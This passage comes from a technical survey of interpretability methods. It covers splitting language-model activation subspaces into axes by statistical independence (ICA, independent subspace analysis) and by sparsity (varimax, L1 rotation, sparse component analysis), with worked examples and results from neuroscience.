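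SASA scored slightly worse on verbal labels. In that test, a language model writes an explanation of a unit from examples and uses it to predict which new passages activate the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group combining several related values is harder to capture in one description. The difference is only a few points, but it directly measures how much is lost by giving a whole subspace a single label.

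They also intervened on the subspaces in Mistral-7B, a larger open model. On prompts that the model would normally answer with the name of a month, month names had a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace cut this to 40.9%, while removing other groups' subspaces left it at about 85%. In the same test for weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. In the opposite experiment, they added a vector from the month group on prompts where month names had a probability of 5.6%, which raised it to as much as 78.7%. Within the dominant month group, the average activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, the kind of structure that a list of separate directions would obscure.

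### Blocks that hold too much or too little

One group in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a distinct region of its six dimensions. The group might represent a single feature of time, or training might have packed several features into it. SASA's penalty does not reliably prevent packing. On artificial data, a group that represents a one-dimensional feature should need only one direction, but such groups still had an effective rank of 4.2 with the penalty, compared with 7.1 without it.

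In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three linear features merged into a single three-dimensional block in artificial data where half the features are linear. Nothing in the selection rule discourages this. A block with spare dimensions can take in another feature with no added penalty, and if both features are active at once, they use one of the $k$ places instead of two.

Reading such a block whole would miss structure in the cross plane, even though a two-dimensional block fits the plane perfectly. The block's length is 1 when one coordinate is active and 1.41 when both are, so it shows how many are active but not which. Preimages do distinguish these cases, because each tip of the cross has its own preimage and so does each corner, whose cosine similarity to the nearest tips is 0.71. A patient reader would end up with eight correct descriptions, four of single properties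 and four of pairs, but nothing in the procedure would show that two signed coordinates generate all eight. A block with ten such coordinates would have $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ combinations to describe.

A block's length does not depend on the axes chosen inside it, but it does depend on the block's size, which someone has to choose. Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, hoping that training would match each feature to a block of the right size, but this failed under every selection rule they tried. When they selected blocks by raw length, the three-dimensional blocks dominated because their codes tend to be longer. When they divided each length by the square root of the block's dimension, the one-dimensional blocks dominated instead. They found that an ideal assignment would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but once a feature had settled in a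 block during the first passes through the data, training could not move it.

The opposite failure is splitting one feature across two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers on the same data with different random seeds. A typical feature needed one or two blocks for a good reconstruction, and which features needed two changed from seed to seed. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run. When a curved shape split, the two blocks covered nearly orthogonal parts of it. Someone who read either block whole would see a projection of the shape and might mistake it for the complete feature.

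They followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialize in the same feature at about the same time, overlapped for a while and then moved apart. Neither doubling nor halving the number of blocks prevented this splitting, and allowing eight active blocks when the data had four features made every feature split. They reduced the splitting with a new selection rule that bars strongly overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 on their harder data set. In two real vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, they found that most features were split among multiple blocks, and they had to disable quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

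In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) start from the same observation that grouping directions does not ensure that a concept ends up in one group. They used outlines that people had drawn around objects in photographs to set the groups' starting directions and to steer training. AI reviewers who did not know which method had produced a group then judged whether its strongest responses shared a specific meaning. The guided groups scored 93.4%, against 67.9% for a featurizer that had the outlines during training but began from ordinary starting directions. Some of the benefit extended to kinds of object left out of the guidance. For those, the best single group detected 66.1% of the images that contained the object, compared with 59.2% without the guided start, at about the same rate of false alarms. The guided groups are better units, but human categories now help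 determine their boundaries, which NDM and the original featurizers leave to the activations and the training settings.

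## The case for splitting by statistical independence

NDM's loss is the same for every rotation inside a block, but the statistical relationship between the coordinates may still depend on the rotation. On the cross plane, the two true coordinates are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. After a 45-degree rotation, knowing one does help, because whenever one coordinate has size 0.71, so does the other. Researchers who split subspaces by statistical independence therefore regard the true axes as properties of the activations.

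Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard way to find such axes. In the textbook example, two people talk at once in a room while two microphones record different mixtures of their voices. If the voices are independent, ICA can separate them without knowing how the room mixed them. PCA generally can't, because it uses only covariances and so imposes independence only up to second order (Comon, 1994, *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*). According to De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, ICA's stronger requirement removes the rotational freedom that PCA leaves.

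An experiment on brain recordings shows why one might trust axes found this way. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes how researchers used 122 sensors to measure magnetic fields around a person's head while the person blinked, moved their eyes sideways and bit down on request. The researchers also put a digital watch a meter away. They used PCA to reduce the signals to a smaller subspace and then ran ICA inside it. Different axes picked up the biting, the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and, after some filtering, the watch. The researchers could recognize these causes because they had arranged most of them, but the causes of a language model's activations are seldom known in advance.

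### Whitening, then a rotation

Inside a subspace with basis $U$, ICA starts from the coordinates $z = U^\top x$ and takes three steps.

1. Center the data by subtracting the mean of $z$.
2. Whiten them. Write the covariance matrix as $C = EDE^\top$, with $E$ orthogonal and $D$ diagonal, and compute $\tilde z = ED^{-1/2}E^\top z$. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Find the orthogonal matrix $W$ for which the coordinates of $y = W\tilde z$ are as far from Gaussian as possible.

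The third step may seem odd, since the goal was independence. The intuition comes from the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed ones. The exact argument starts from the mutual information of the coordinates,

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b) = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y).$$

This is the total correlation from Huang and Hahn's interpretation of NDM, with single coordinates in place of blocks. Rotation again leaves $H(y)$ unchanged, so it can lower the total correlation only by lowering the sum of the separate entropies $H(y_i)$. Among variables with variance 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so lowering this sum means making the coordinates less Gaussian overall. Someone who accepts total correlation as a reason to divide activation space into blocks has the same reason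 to keep dividing inside a block.

Whitening uses all the information in the covariance matrix. A 32-dimensional block has $32^2 = 1{,}024$ unknown mixing coefficients, and whitening leaves 496 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of rotation angles that NDM left undetermined.

Entropy is hard to estimate from samples, so Hyvärinen and Oja replace it with a simpler contrast function, the score that the rotation step maximizes. For a coordinate $y$ with variance 1 and a standard Gaussian $\nu$, it is

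$$J(y) \propto \big(\mathbb{E}[G(y)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u.$$

Their FastICA algorithm begins with a random unit vector $w$ and repeats the update

$$w^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde z\, g(w^\top \tilde z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w^\top \tilde z)\big]\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w^+}{\|w^+\|},$$

where $g = \tanh$ is the derivative of $G$ and the averages run over the sample. It stops when $w$ no longer turns, apart from a possible change of sign. To get all the axes at once, one updates every row of $W$ and then replaces $W$ by $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$. This makes the rows perpendicular again, so that two of them can't settle on the same direction.

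### When the answer is unique

Suppose the centered coordinates are a mixture $z = As$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the entries of $s$, the sources, are independent and not constant. Comon proved in 1994 that the distribution of $z$ then determines the columns of $A$, up to order, sign and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace the result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

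In a whitened plane, one theorem follows from the other in a few steps. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sources, and suppose that rotating by $\theta$ gives a second pair of independent coordinates, $s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ and $-s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, both sources have nonzero weights in both sums, so both must be Gaussian. If at least one source isn't Gaussian, $\theta$ must be a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation can only swap the axes or flip their signs.

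Two Gaussian sources defeat the method completely. After whitening, their joint density is

$$p(y_1,y_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{y_1^2+y_2^2}{2}\Big),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Every pair of perpendicular axes then gives independent coordinates, and no amount of data can favor one pair. If only part of a subspace is Gaussian, one can at least isolate the rest. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, proved that the non-Gaussian part is unique as a subspace exactly when its dimension is as small as possible.

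The directions that the theorem recovers need not be perpendicular. Suppose that the second arm of the cross leaned over, so that the two sources moved the activation along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, 53 degrees apart. No orthonormal basis contains both directions, but ICA would still recover them, because whitening stretches the plane until the arms are perpendicular and undoing the stretch tilts them back. Each source then has a writing direction and a reading direction. Changing the first source moves the activation along its writing direction, $(1,0)$, but reading its value requires projecting onto a multiple of $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the other arm. Top-activating examples depend on the reading direction, and steering depends on the writing direction. If the new axes must be a rotation of the old ones, one can use the orthogonal matrix closest to the ICA solution, as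 Hyvärinen and Oja do for removing noise from images, but the coordinates will be somewhat less independent.

A subspace may also contain more sources than it has dimensions. Wang and Seigal note that one can then no longer recover the sources' values but may still recover their directions. If no source is Gaussian, one can recover the directions as long as no two coincide. FastICA can't recover them all, since it returns at most as many axes as there are dimensions.

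### Kurtosis on the cross and the ring

Excess kurtosis is the simplest measure of non-Gaussianity and is easy to compute by hand on both example planes. For a variable $y$ with mean zero, it is $\mathbb{E}[y^4]/\mathbb{E}[y^2]^2 - 3$. Each true coordinate on the cross plane has variance 0.1. Its only nonzero values are $\pm1$, so its fourth moment is also 0.1 and its excess kurtosis is $0.1/0.01 - 3 = 7$.

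Other directions follow from two rules. For independent variables, the unnormalized quantity $\mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]^2$ is additive, and multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies it by $\alpha^4$. After both coordinates have been rescaled to variance 1, every direction has variance 1, so the direction at angle $t$ has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa(t) = 7\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

This equals 7 on the true axes and falls to 3.5 at 45 degrees. The log-cosh average gives the same ranking. It is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.299 at 45 degrees and 0.247 on the true axes, so the true axes are again the farthest from Gaussian. ICA therefore recovers the arms of the cross, which PCA could not identify.

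On the ring plane, the coordinate of day $k$ along the direction at angle $t$ is $\cos(\varphi_k - t)$. Its fourth power is

$$\cos^4 u = \tfrac38 + \tfrac12\cos 2u + \tfrac18\cos 4u, \qquad u = \varphi_k - t,$$

and both cosine terms average to zero over seven evenly spaced days. The fourth moment is thus $\tfrac38$ in every direction, the variance is $\tfrac12$, and the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{3/8}{1/4} - 3 = -1.5$$

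at every angle. Kurtosis chooses nothing. The log-cosh contrast does depend on the angle, but summed over two perpendicular axes it varies by less than a millionth of its value, which sampling noise would swamp.

The ring is far from Gaussian in every direction but has no preferred axes. A large kurtosis therefore shows that an axis is real only if the kurtosis falls as the direction turns away from that axis.

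### Independent groups

The idea of independence can still apply to the ring if we require independence between groups of coordinates instead of single ones. Jean-François Cardoso proposed this extension in 1998, and researchers now usually call it independent subspace analysis. The model is still $z = As$, but $s$ consists of several vectors $s_1, \dots, s_m$ that are independent of one another, while the coordinates within each vector may depend on each other in any way.

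Suppose a four-dimensional subspace holds the weekday ring in one plane and a statistically independent ring of months in another. A rotation in four dimensions has six free angles. Independence between the rings fixes the two planes, and therefore four of the angles. The other two, one in each plane, stay free because rotating a ring within its own plane doesn't affect its independence from the other ring.

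In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) maximized the independence between the lengths of photographs' projections onto small subspaces, rather than between the outputs of single filters as in ordinary ICA. These lengths signaled a feature regardless of its phase or small shifts in position, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do. Block-sparse featurizers use length in the same way but optimize for sparsity instead of independence.

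Independent subspace analysis is trivial without a further condition, because one can always put all the coordinates in a single group. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, therefore required each group to be irreducible, meaning that it contains no independent part of lower dimension. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the division into such groups is then unique. The weekday ring meets the condition. Two independent coordinates that take finitely many values would place the points on a complete grid, and seven points can form such a grid only as a single row or column, not as a ring. With this condition, the case for independence is also a case for reading a subspace whole, because independence determines the irreducible groups but not the axes inside them.

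### From word vectors to whole layers

ICA reached language research through word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) tested whether ICA's axes concentrate a word's meaning in a few coordinates. They kept only the $k$ largest coordinates of each word and measured how well similarities between the shortened vectors matched standard ratings of word similarity. With ten coordinates, the average correlation over six tests was 0.39 on the ICA axes, 0.27 on PCA axes and 0.20 on the original ones. With a single coordinate, ICA scored 0.21 and varimax, a close relative of kurtosis-based ICA, scored 0.19. With 300 coordinates, every set of axes scored 0.48, since the choice of axes affects only how many coordinates are needed to capture the information in the vectors.

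Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the layers of three language models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected a million activations per layer from a sample of the Pile, a large collection of texts. Ordinary FastICA works badly on such data. Some tokens have activation vectors so long that they distort the whitening, and a few axes keep oscillating, so the run never formally converges even when most axes have settled.

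They changed FastICA in three ways. They divided each activation by its length before centering. When the strict stopping rule failed, they accepted a layer if 95% of its axes had settled and flagged the rest as unstable, which means about 38 axes can still be moving in a 768-dimensional layer. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of axes and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. Ordinary FastICA with the strict rule succeeded on 2 of GPT-2's twelve layers. Normalizing alone raised this to 8, the looser stopping rule alone to 6, and the two together to 10, with 21.5% fewer iterations in total.

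Convergence doesn't prove that the axes mean anything. Nine layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 normalized activations, compared with eight with a million, even though 1,000 points barely determine the covariance of a 768-dimensional space.

The kurtosis results are better evidence. ICA directions had far higher excess kurtosis than random directions, whose kurtosis stayed near zero in all three models. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so this mainly confirms that such directions exist and that ICA found them. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder directions fell between the other two groups, although sparse autoencoders aren't trained for kurtosis. Liu and Han take this as a hint that non-Gaussianity is a common property of learned features.

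They also measured how much text a component needs. For each component (one ICA axis with its scores), they took examples where it was strong and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. They stopped once the component was again among the fifteen strongest with the right sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. ICA is therefore likely to separate single words and fixed phrases more sharply than topics or other broad properties of a passage.

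### Testing the components

Liu and Han had annotators label 50 settled components sampled from each model. Each component has a positive and a negative side that may respond to different things, and the annotators labeled the side with the strongest example. They looked at examples of various strengths, proposed a label, and then wrote prompts that should or should not activate the component. A GPT-2 component labeled "After" scored −22.4 on that word in "after I finished my homework" and −1.0 on "when" in the same place. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 in advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 in a matched sentence about leaving a dinner.

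Annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common type, with 54 components, was tied mainly to a single word or a few related words. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with new prompts and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The expert often narrowed the label, for example from "Scientific research, Citation" to the final period of a title in a reference list.

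These are good results, but the second expert had seen the first label, and Liu and Han didn't audit random, PCA or SAE directions the same way. The audit shows that people can describe most ICA axes, but not how much better they would do with these than with other axes, which someone choosing a rotation needs to know.

Two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, make that comparison. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as whether an article is world news, from only a few coordinates. ICA was competitive with public SAEs, beat some smaller SAEs on one Gemma layer, and was consistently better than PCA. The PCA result matters most here because ICA and PCA describe the same space when ICA keeps every dimension. Any advantage with few coordinates must then come from the choice of axes.

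The other test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the coordinates most associated with one class to zero and checks whether this harms detection of that class more than detection of others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of coordinates were removed, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it at larger numbers. ICA has far fewer directions than an SAE, so removing many of them takes out a large part of its basis. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

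Most ICA directions overlapped only moderately with the nearest SAE direction. Among the audited components, cosine similarity was typically 0.42 to 0.44 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. Within a sentence, SAE directions tended to peak at one token, while an ICA component for finance stayed active from "bank" through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Neither method reproduces the other's axes, so we can't use agreement between them as general evidence for either set.

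All of this concerns whole layers. Liu and Han did not test ICA inside a subspace found by NDM or another method. It should be easier there in one respect, because a small subspace has far fewer free angles than a 768-dimensional layer, which has 294,528. But the normalization needs care, because dividing each projection by its own length would erase any variable that the subspace encodes in length. One of the puzzling GPT-2 subspaces may encode a variable this way.

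### Dependent concepts and forced axes

The most serious objection is that real concepts are rarely independent. Legal and financial language, for example, often occur together. Because whitening makes all the coordinates uncorrelated on the corpus, ICA can't give each of these correlated concepts its own coordinate, and at least one axis has to mix them. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) describes the general dilemma, which is that full independence is too strong an assumption for many real systems, but relaxing it too far leaves the axes no longer unique.

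Mutually exclusive concepts, which NDM is designed to gather in one block, cause a different problem. Suppose that spring, summer, autumn and winter occur equally often and lie in a plane at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Hyvärinen and Oja use these four points to show that uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates independent, because each season is then one of the four combinations of two signs. ICA would return these diagonal axes. One would separate spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other would separate summer and autumn from winter and spring. Both distinctions are legitimate, but the arithmetic of four points would be the only evidence that they are the network's own concepts.

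The corpus can change this answer. Let only a share $q$ of the inputs mention a season, and let the rest sit at the origin. The excess kurtosis is then

$$\frac2q - 3 \ \text{ on the axes through the seasons}, \qquad \frac1q - 3 \ \text{ on the diagonals}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ the values are 17 and 7, and maximizing non-Gaussianity selects the axes through the seasons. With $q = 1$ they are −1 and −2, so it selects the diagonals instead. The choice switches at $q = \tfrac12$. Two analysts who fit ICA, one to general text and the other to weather reports, could therefore find different axes in the same plane of the same network. Defenders of ICA can reply that independence was always a claim about a network on a distribution of inputs, and Liu and Han count it as an advantage that refitting on new data takes little compute. That reply is reasonable as long as nobody presents the axes as a property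 of the network alone.

The contrast function also matters, especially when the data contain outliers. Changing one of 10,000 draws from a standard Gaussian to 20 adds $20^4/10{,}000 = 16$ to the fourth moment and raises the excess kurtosis from about 0 to almost 15, twice the value on the true axes of the cross. It changes the log-cosh average by less than 3%. Language-model activations contain such extreme values, which is a good reason to use log-cosh and to normalize first.

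Finally, FastICA returns axes even when the data have none. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when the ICA model doesn't hold, the method finds the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. On the ring or a Gaussian cloud, those directions depend on sampling noise, as they do for PCA. Refitting on fresh data shows whether the same axes return, and low kurtosis along an axis can be a warning sign. Of the eight components that Liu and Han's annotators could not label, six had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with only one of the 127 confidently labeled components.

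## The case for splitting by sparsity

Suppose we describe each input on the cross plane by listing the axes on which its coordinate isn't zero. On the true axes, the lists for inputs away from the origin average 1.05 entries, because nearly all such inputs lie on a single arm. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the average rises to 1.95, because every input on an arm now has two nonzero coordinates. Researchers who split subspaces by sparsity choose the axes that give the shorter lists. They assume that any one input contains only a few of the many things a network can represent. If so, these axes are the most likely to match separate causes, and a reader needs only a few labels to explain an activation.

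ICA finds the same axes on the cross plane, but it assumes the two coordinates are independent. The sparsity argument requires only that the causes are usually absent and don't always appear together.

### Scores, loadings and extra directions

People use the word "sparse" for three different procedures, two of which are rotations. Let $Z$ be the matrix of coordinates of $n$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per axis. Statisticians call these coordinates scores. The columns of a second matrix, $U$, are the axes written in the network's own $d$ coordinates, and its entries are called loadings. A rotation $Q$ changes $Z$ to $ZQ$ and $U$ to $UQ$. We can choose $Q$ to make the scores sparse, so that each input uses few axes, or to make the loadings sparse, so that each axis involves few neurons.

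These goals can conflict. Imagine that the cross plane lies in a layer of four neurons, with its arms along

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1).$$

The scores are sparsest when the axes lie along the arms of the cross. But turning the axes by 45 degrees gives $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, each of which involves two neurons instead of four, so a rotation chosen to make the loadings sparse would return the diagonals of the cross.

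Sparse loadings are a sensible goal when the original variables are meaningful on their own. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) describes this use in Earth science and suggests why it works when each measured variable depends on only one hidden factor. The individual entries of a residual stream may not be meaningful, so it is usually better to make the scores sparse there.

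The third procedure is to learn more directions than the subspace has dimensions, as a sparse autoencoder does. Those directions can't form a basis, so the same point can have many sets of coefficients. This gives the method more ways to make the coefficients sparse, and it no longer has to choose between rotations.

### The varimax criterion

Varimax is the best-known rotation rule. Write $y_{ij}$ for the coordinate of input $i$ on axis $j$ after the rotation, so that $Y = ZQ$. Varimax squares the coordinates, computes the variance of the squares on each axis, and adds up the results:

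$$V(Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{b}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_{ij}^4 - \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

The variance of the squares is large when a few inputs have large coordinates and the rest are near zero. On a true axis of the cross plane, the squared coordinate is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the two axes together score 0.18. At 45 degrees, the fourth moment on each axis is 0.065 and the mean square is 0.1, so the variance is $0.065 - 0.01 = 0.055$ and the total is 0.11. At an angle $\theta$ from the true axes, the score is $0.18 - 0.07\sin^2 2\theta$, which peaks exactly on the arms.

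In a plane, one can solve for the best angle directly. Above two dimensions a common algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Compute $Y = ZQ$ and the mean square $m_j$ on each axis.
2. Compute $G = Z^\top\big(Y^{(3)} - Y\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\big)$, where $Y^{(3)}$ has every entry of $Y$ cubed. Up to a constant, $G$ is the slope of $V$.
3. Replace $Q$ by the orthogonal matrix closest to $G$. If $G = P\Sigma R^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, this is $PR^\top$.

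Cubing gives the largest coordinates the most influence, so each pass turns the axes further toward inputs that already stand out on them. The process stops when $V$ no longer rises, possibly at a local optimum. *BOOOM* (2026), which uses varimax to test a general optimizer, warns of this.

Varimax comes from psychology. Louis Leon Thurstone looked for rotations that gave factors a "simple structure" with many entries near zero, and judged them partly by whether plotted points formed streaks running out from the origin. Henry Kaiser turned this goal into the formula above in 1958. Anderson and Rubin had proved in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are Gaussian, and textbooks have repeated that objection ever since while still recommending varimax. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) tried to explain why varimax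 had worked despite the objection.

Kaiser suggested first rescaling every row of the matrix to length 1, and the varimax function in the programming language R does so by default. This refinement is risky for activations. Most inputs on the cross plane sit at the origin, and with a little noise, the rescaling would scatter them around the unit circle and give them the same weight as the inputs that carry information.

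### When varimax recovers the true factors

Rohe and Zeng consider a large table $A$, such as one that records which articles contain which words. They assume that its entries are independent given the hidden factors and have the average

$$\mathbb{E}(A \mid Z, Y) = ZBY^\top,$$

where $Z$ now holds the true factors of the rows, $Y$ those of the columns, and $B$ is a small matrix that connects them. PCA finds the subspace spanned by the columns of $Z$. If the entries of $Z$ are independent and come from a distribution with positive excess kurtosis, a varimax rotation of the principal components then estimates the columns themselves, up to order and sign. Rohe and Zeng prove this first for unlimited data and then for a large, noisy table.

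The proof depends on the same fact as ICA, that independent non-Gaussian variables have preferred axes. After whitening, the second term of $V$ is constant, and maximizing the rest amounts to maximizing the summed kurtosis. Sparsity matters because it produces the heavy tails. Take a variable $X$ with mean zero that is nonzero with probability $p$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2 \le p\,\mathbb{E}[X^4], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^4]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2} - 3 \ \ge\ \frac1p - 3.$$

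The excess kurtosis is therefore positive whenever $X$ is active less than a third of the time. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable with any mean has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero with probability above 5/6. Each coordinate of the cross is zero with probability 0.9, so it meets this condition. On this account, when Thurstone and his successors checked for many near-zero entries, they were unknowingly checking the condition under which the rotation is unique.

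Rohe and Zeng illustrate the method with 300,000 *New York Times* articles and a vocabulary of 102,660 words. Plots of the principal components against each other show Thurstone's streaks at odd angles, and the rotation aligns them with the axes. Before rotating, they still had to clean up the subspace by dropping 12 of the 50 components they had computed, because those 12 were concentrated on relatively few articles.

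A varimax rotation also needs enough data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied $b$ independent factors of variance 1 with an unknown rotation and no noise. If the kurtosis stays clearly above the Gaussian value, the number of samples $n$ must be at least on the order of $b^2$, which is also enough up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. Their proof shows that when $n$ is far below $b^2$, axes that point at individual inputs score higher than the true axes. An input's squared length is about $b$, so an axis pointing straight at it produces a fourth power of about $b^2$. Doing this for $b/2$ inputs adds about $b^3$ to the total of fourth powers, while the true axes score only about $nb$.

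For a 256-dimensional block, $b^2$ is about 65,000, far below the million activations that Huang and Hahn collected. But the logarithmic factor is about 190 at a million samples, so a million may not be enough. The requirement also grows as the kurtosis approaches the Gaussian value. A million samples are much more likely to be enough for a 32-dimensional block.

These theorems describe the best possible rotation, which an algorithm might not find. Bing, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* that none of the usual varimax algorithms has a guarantee. They propose finding one axis $q$ at a time, by maximizing the average of $(q^\top u_i)^4$ over unit vectors $q$, where $u_i$ holds the whitened scores of input $i$. They repeat this from different starting points, then make the axes perpendicular. For this version, they prove error bounds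 that no method could improve by more than a logarithmic factor, if the signal isn't too weak.

For the four seasons, ICA's choice of axes depended on how often the text mentions a season, because any departure from the Gaussian counts in ICA. Varimax favors only high kurtosis, and kurtosis is always higher on the axes through the seasons than on the diagonals. Varimax would therefore give the same axes for general text and for weather reports.

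### Adding up absolute values

Another way to measure sparsity is to add up the absolute values of an input's coordinates, a total known as the $\ell_1$ norm, and choose the rotation with the smallest average. Rotation preserves length, so the total is smallest for an input whose whole length lies on one axis. On the cross plane, the averages are

$$0.18 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.20 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.18 + 0.01)\times\sqrt2 \approx 0.27$$

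on the true axes and at 45 degrees. Musacchio gives a simulated example with two brain processes that partly overlap in time. PCA found their plane but mixed them on its axes. Trying 720 angles and keeping the one with the lowest average raised the mean correlation with the true processes from about 0.63 to 0.85.

Turning the axes makes an input on an arm more expensive, from 1 to 1.41, but makes one with both coordinates active cheaper, from 2 to 1.41. The preference for the true axes therefore weakens as the causes overlap more. If two equally common causes of equal strength overlap for a share $s$ of the time each is active, the diagonals win when

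$$\sqrt2\,(2 - s) < 2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s > 2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.59.$$

Zimnik and colleagues report the same limit, at about 58%. Beyond it, one axis shows what the two causes have in common and the other shows how they differ. They consider this acceptable because, if two processes almost always run together, the data give little reason to call them separate.

Below the limit, this criterion can separate causes that the other methods can't. Suppose that legal and financial language each occur in 10% of passages, with strength 1, and that half of the passages with one also have the other. Their correlation is 0.44, so ICA can't give each its own coordinate. If the data are not centered, varimax also fails, because the fourth power gives extra weight to the long combined vectors. Its score is higher at 45 degrees (0.225) than on the true axes (0.18). The average absolute total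 is correctly lower on the true axes (0.20) than at 45 degrees (0.21), though noise could reverse such a small difference.

On the weekday ring, neither rule strongly favors any orientation of the axes. The varimax score is exactly 0.25 at every angle. The average absolute total ranges only from 1.268 to 1.276, a difference of about 0.6%, compared with 34% on the cross plane. It reaches its minimum at seven orientations, each with an axis through one of the days. An optimizer will still return one of them. A reader may then label the axis "Monday" from its top-activating examples, although an axis through Thursday would have scored equally well.

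### Sparse components in brain recordings

Zimnik and colleagues tested this idea on recordings of animals whose behavior was known. Their sparse component analysis (SCA) finds the subspace and the axes together. Let $X$ hold the activity of $N$ neurons at $T$ points in time. SCA minimizes

$$\|W(X - XUV)\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\|XU\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\|VV^\top - I\|^2.$$

The factors are the columns of $XU$, and $V$ maps them back to the neurons. The first term measures reconstruction error, with weights $W$ that stop periods of strong firing from dominating. The second term makes each factor active at few times, and the third keeps the factors' directions in neural space close to perpendicular. Without the third term, the method could lower the second term by splitting one process into several nearly parallel factors.

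In one experiment, monkeys saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached for the target, held still, and returned. Single neurons and PCA factors were often active through several of these phases. For each of the eight SCA factors, more than 60% of the variation between targets occurred in a single phase (preparation, movement or holding a posture). SCA was not given the times when the phases began or ended. Its factors explained almost exactly as much of the recordings as the PCA factors did, so the improvement came from the choice of axes.

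Zimnik and colleagues also used the known phases to construct separate sets of factors for preparation, movement and posture. They then reconstructed each SCA factor from just one of these sets. The average fit was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for PCA factors and 0.72 for randomly rotated ones. As a control, they applied SCA to the waiting period alone, which should have no separate early and late processes. The resulting factors were no more concentrated in time than PCA factors, which is good evidence that the penalty doesn't simply create sparse factors.

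Using a sparsity rule mattered more than which rule was used. On a score for how strongly factors concentrate in one phase, SCA reached 1.30, PCA followed by varimax 1.12, and ICA 1.05. Zimnik and colleagues include the varimax version in their software as a fast approximation. ICA was more sensitive to the number of factors requested and tended to split activity too finely when that number was high. Results were similar in mating worms, which have a very different nervous system. The typical SCA factor had a correlation of 0.47 with its best-matching behavior, compared with 0.37 for PCA.

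In another task, monkeys turned pedals with the left arm, the right arm or both. SCA found separate factors for the two arms, and both sets became active when the arms moved together. Sparsity can separate the arms because each sometimes moved alone. But the factors for one arm trace loops as the pedal goes around, and the rounder a loop is, the less the sparsity penalty favors any particular axes within its plane, as with the weekday ring.

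### One-hot codes in image classifiers

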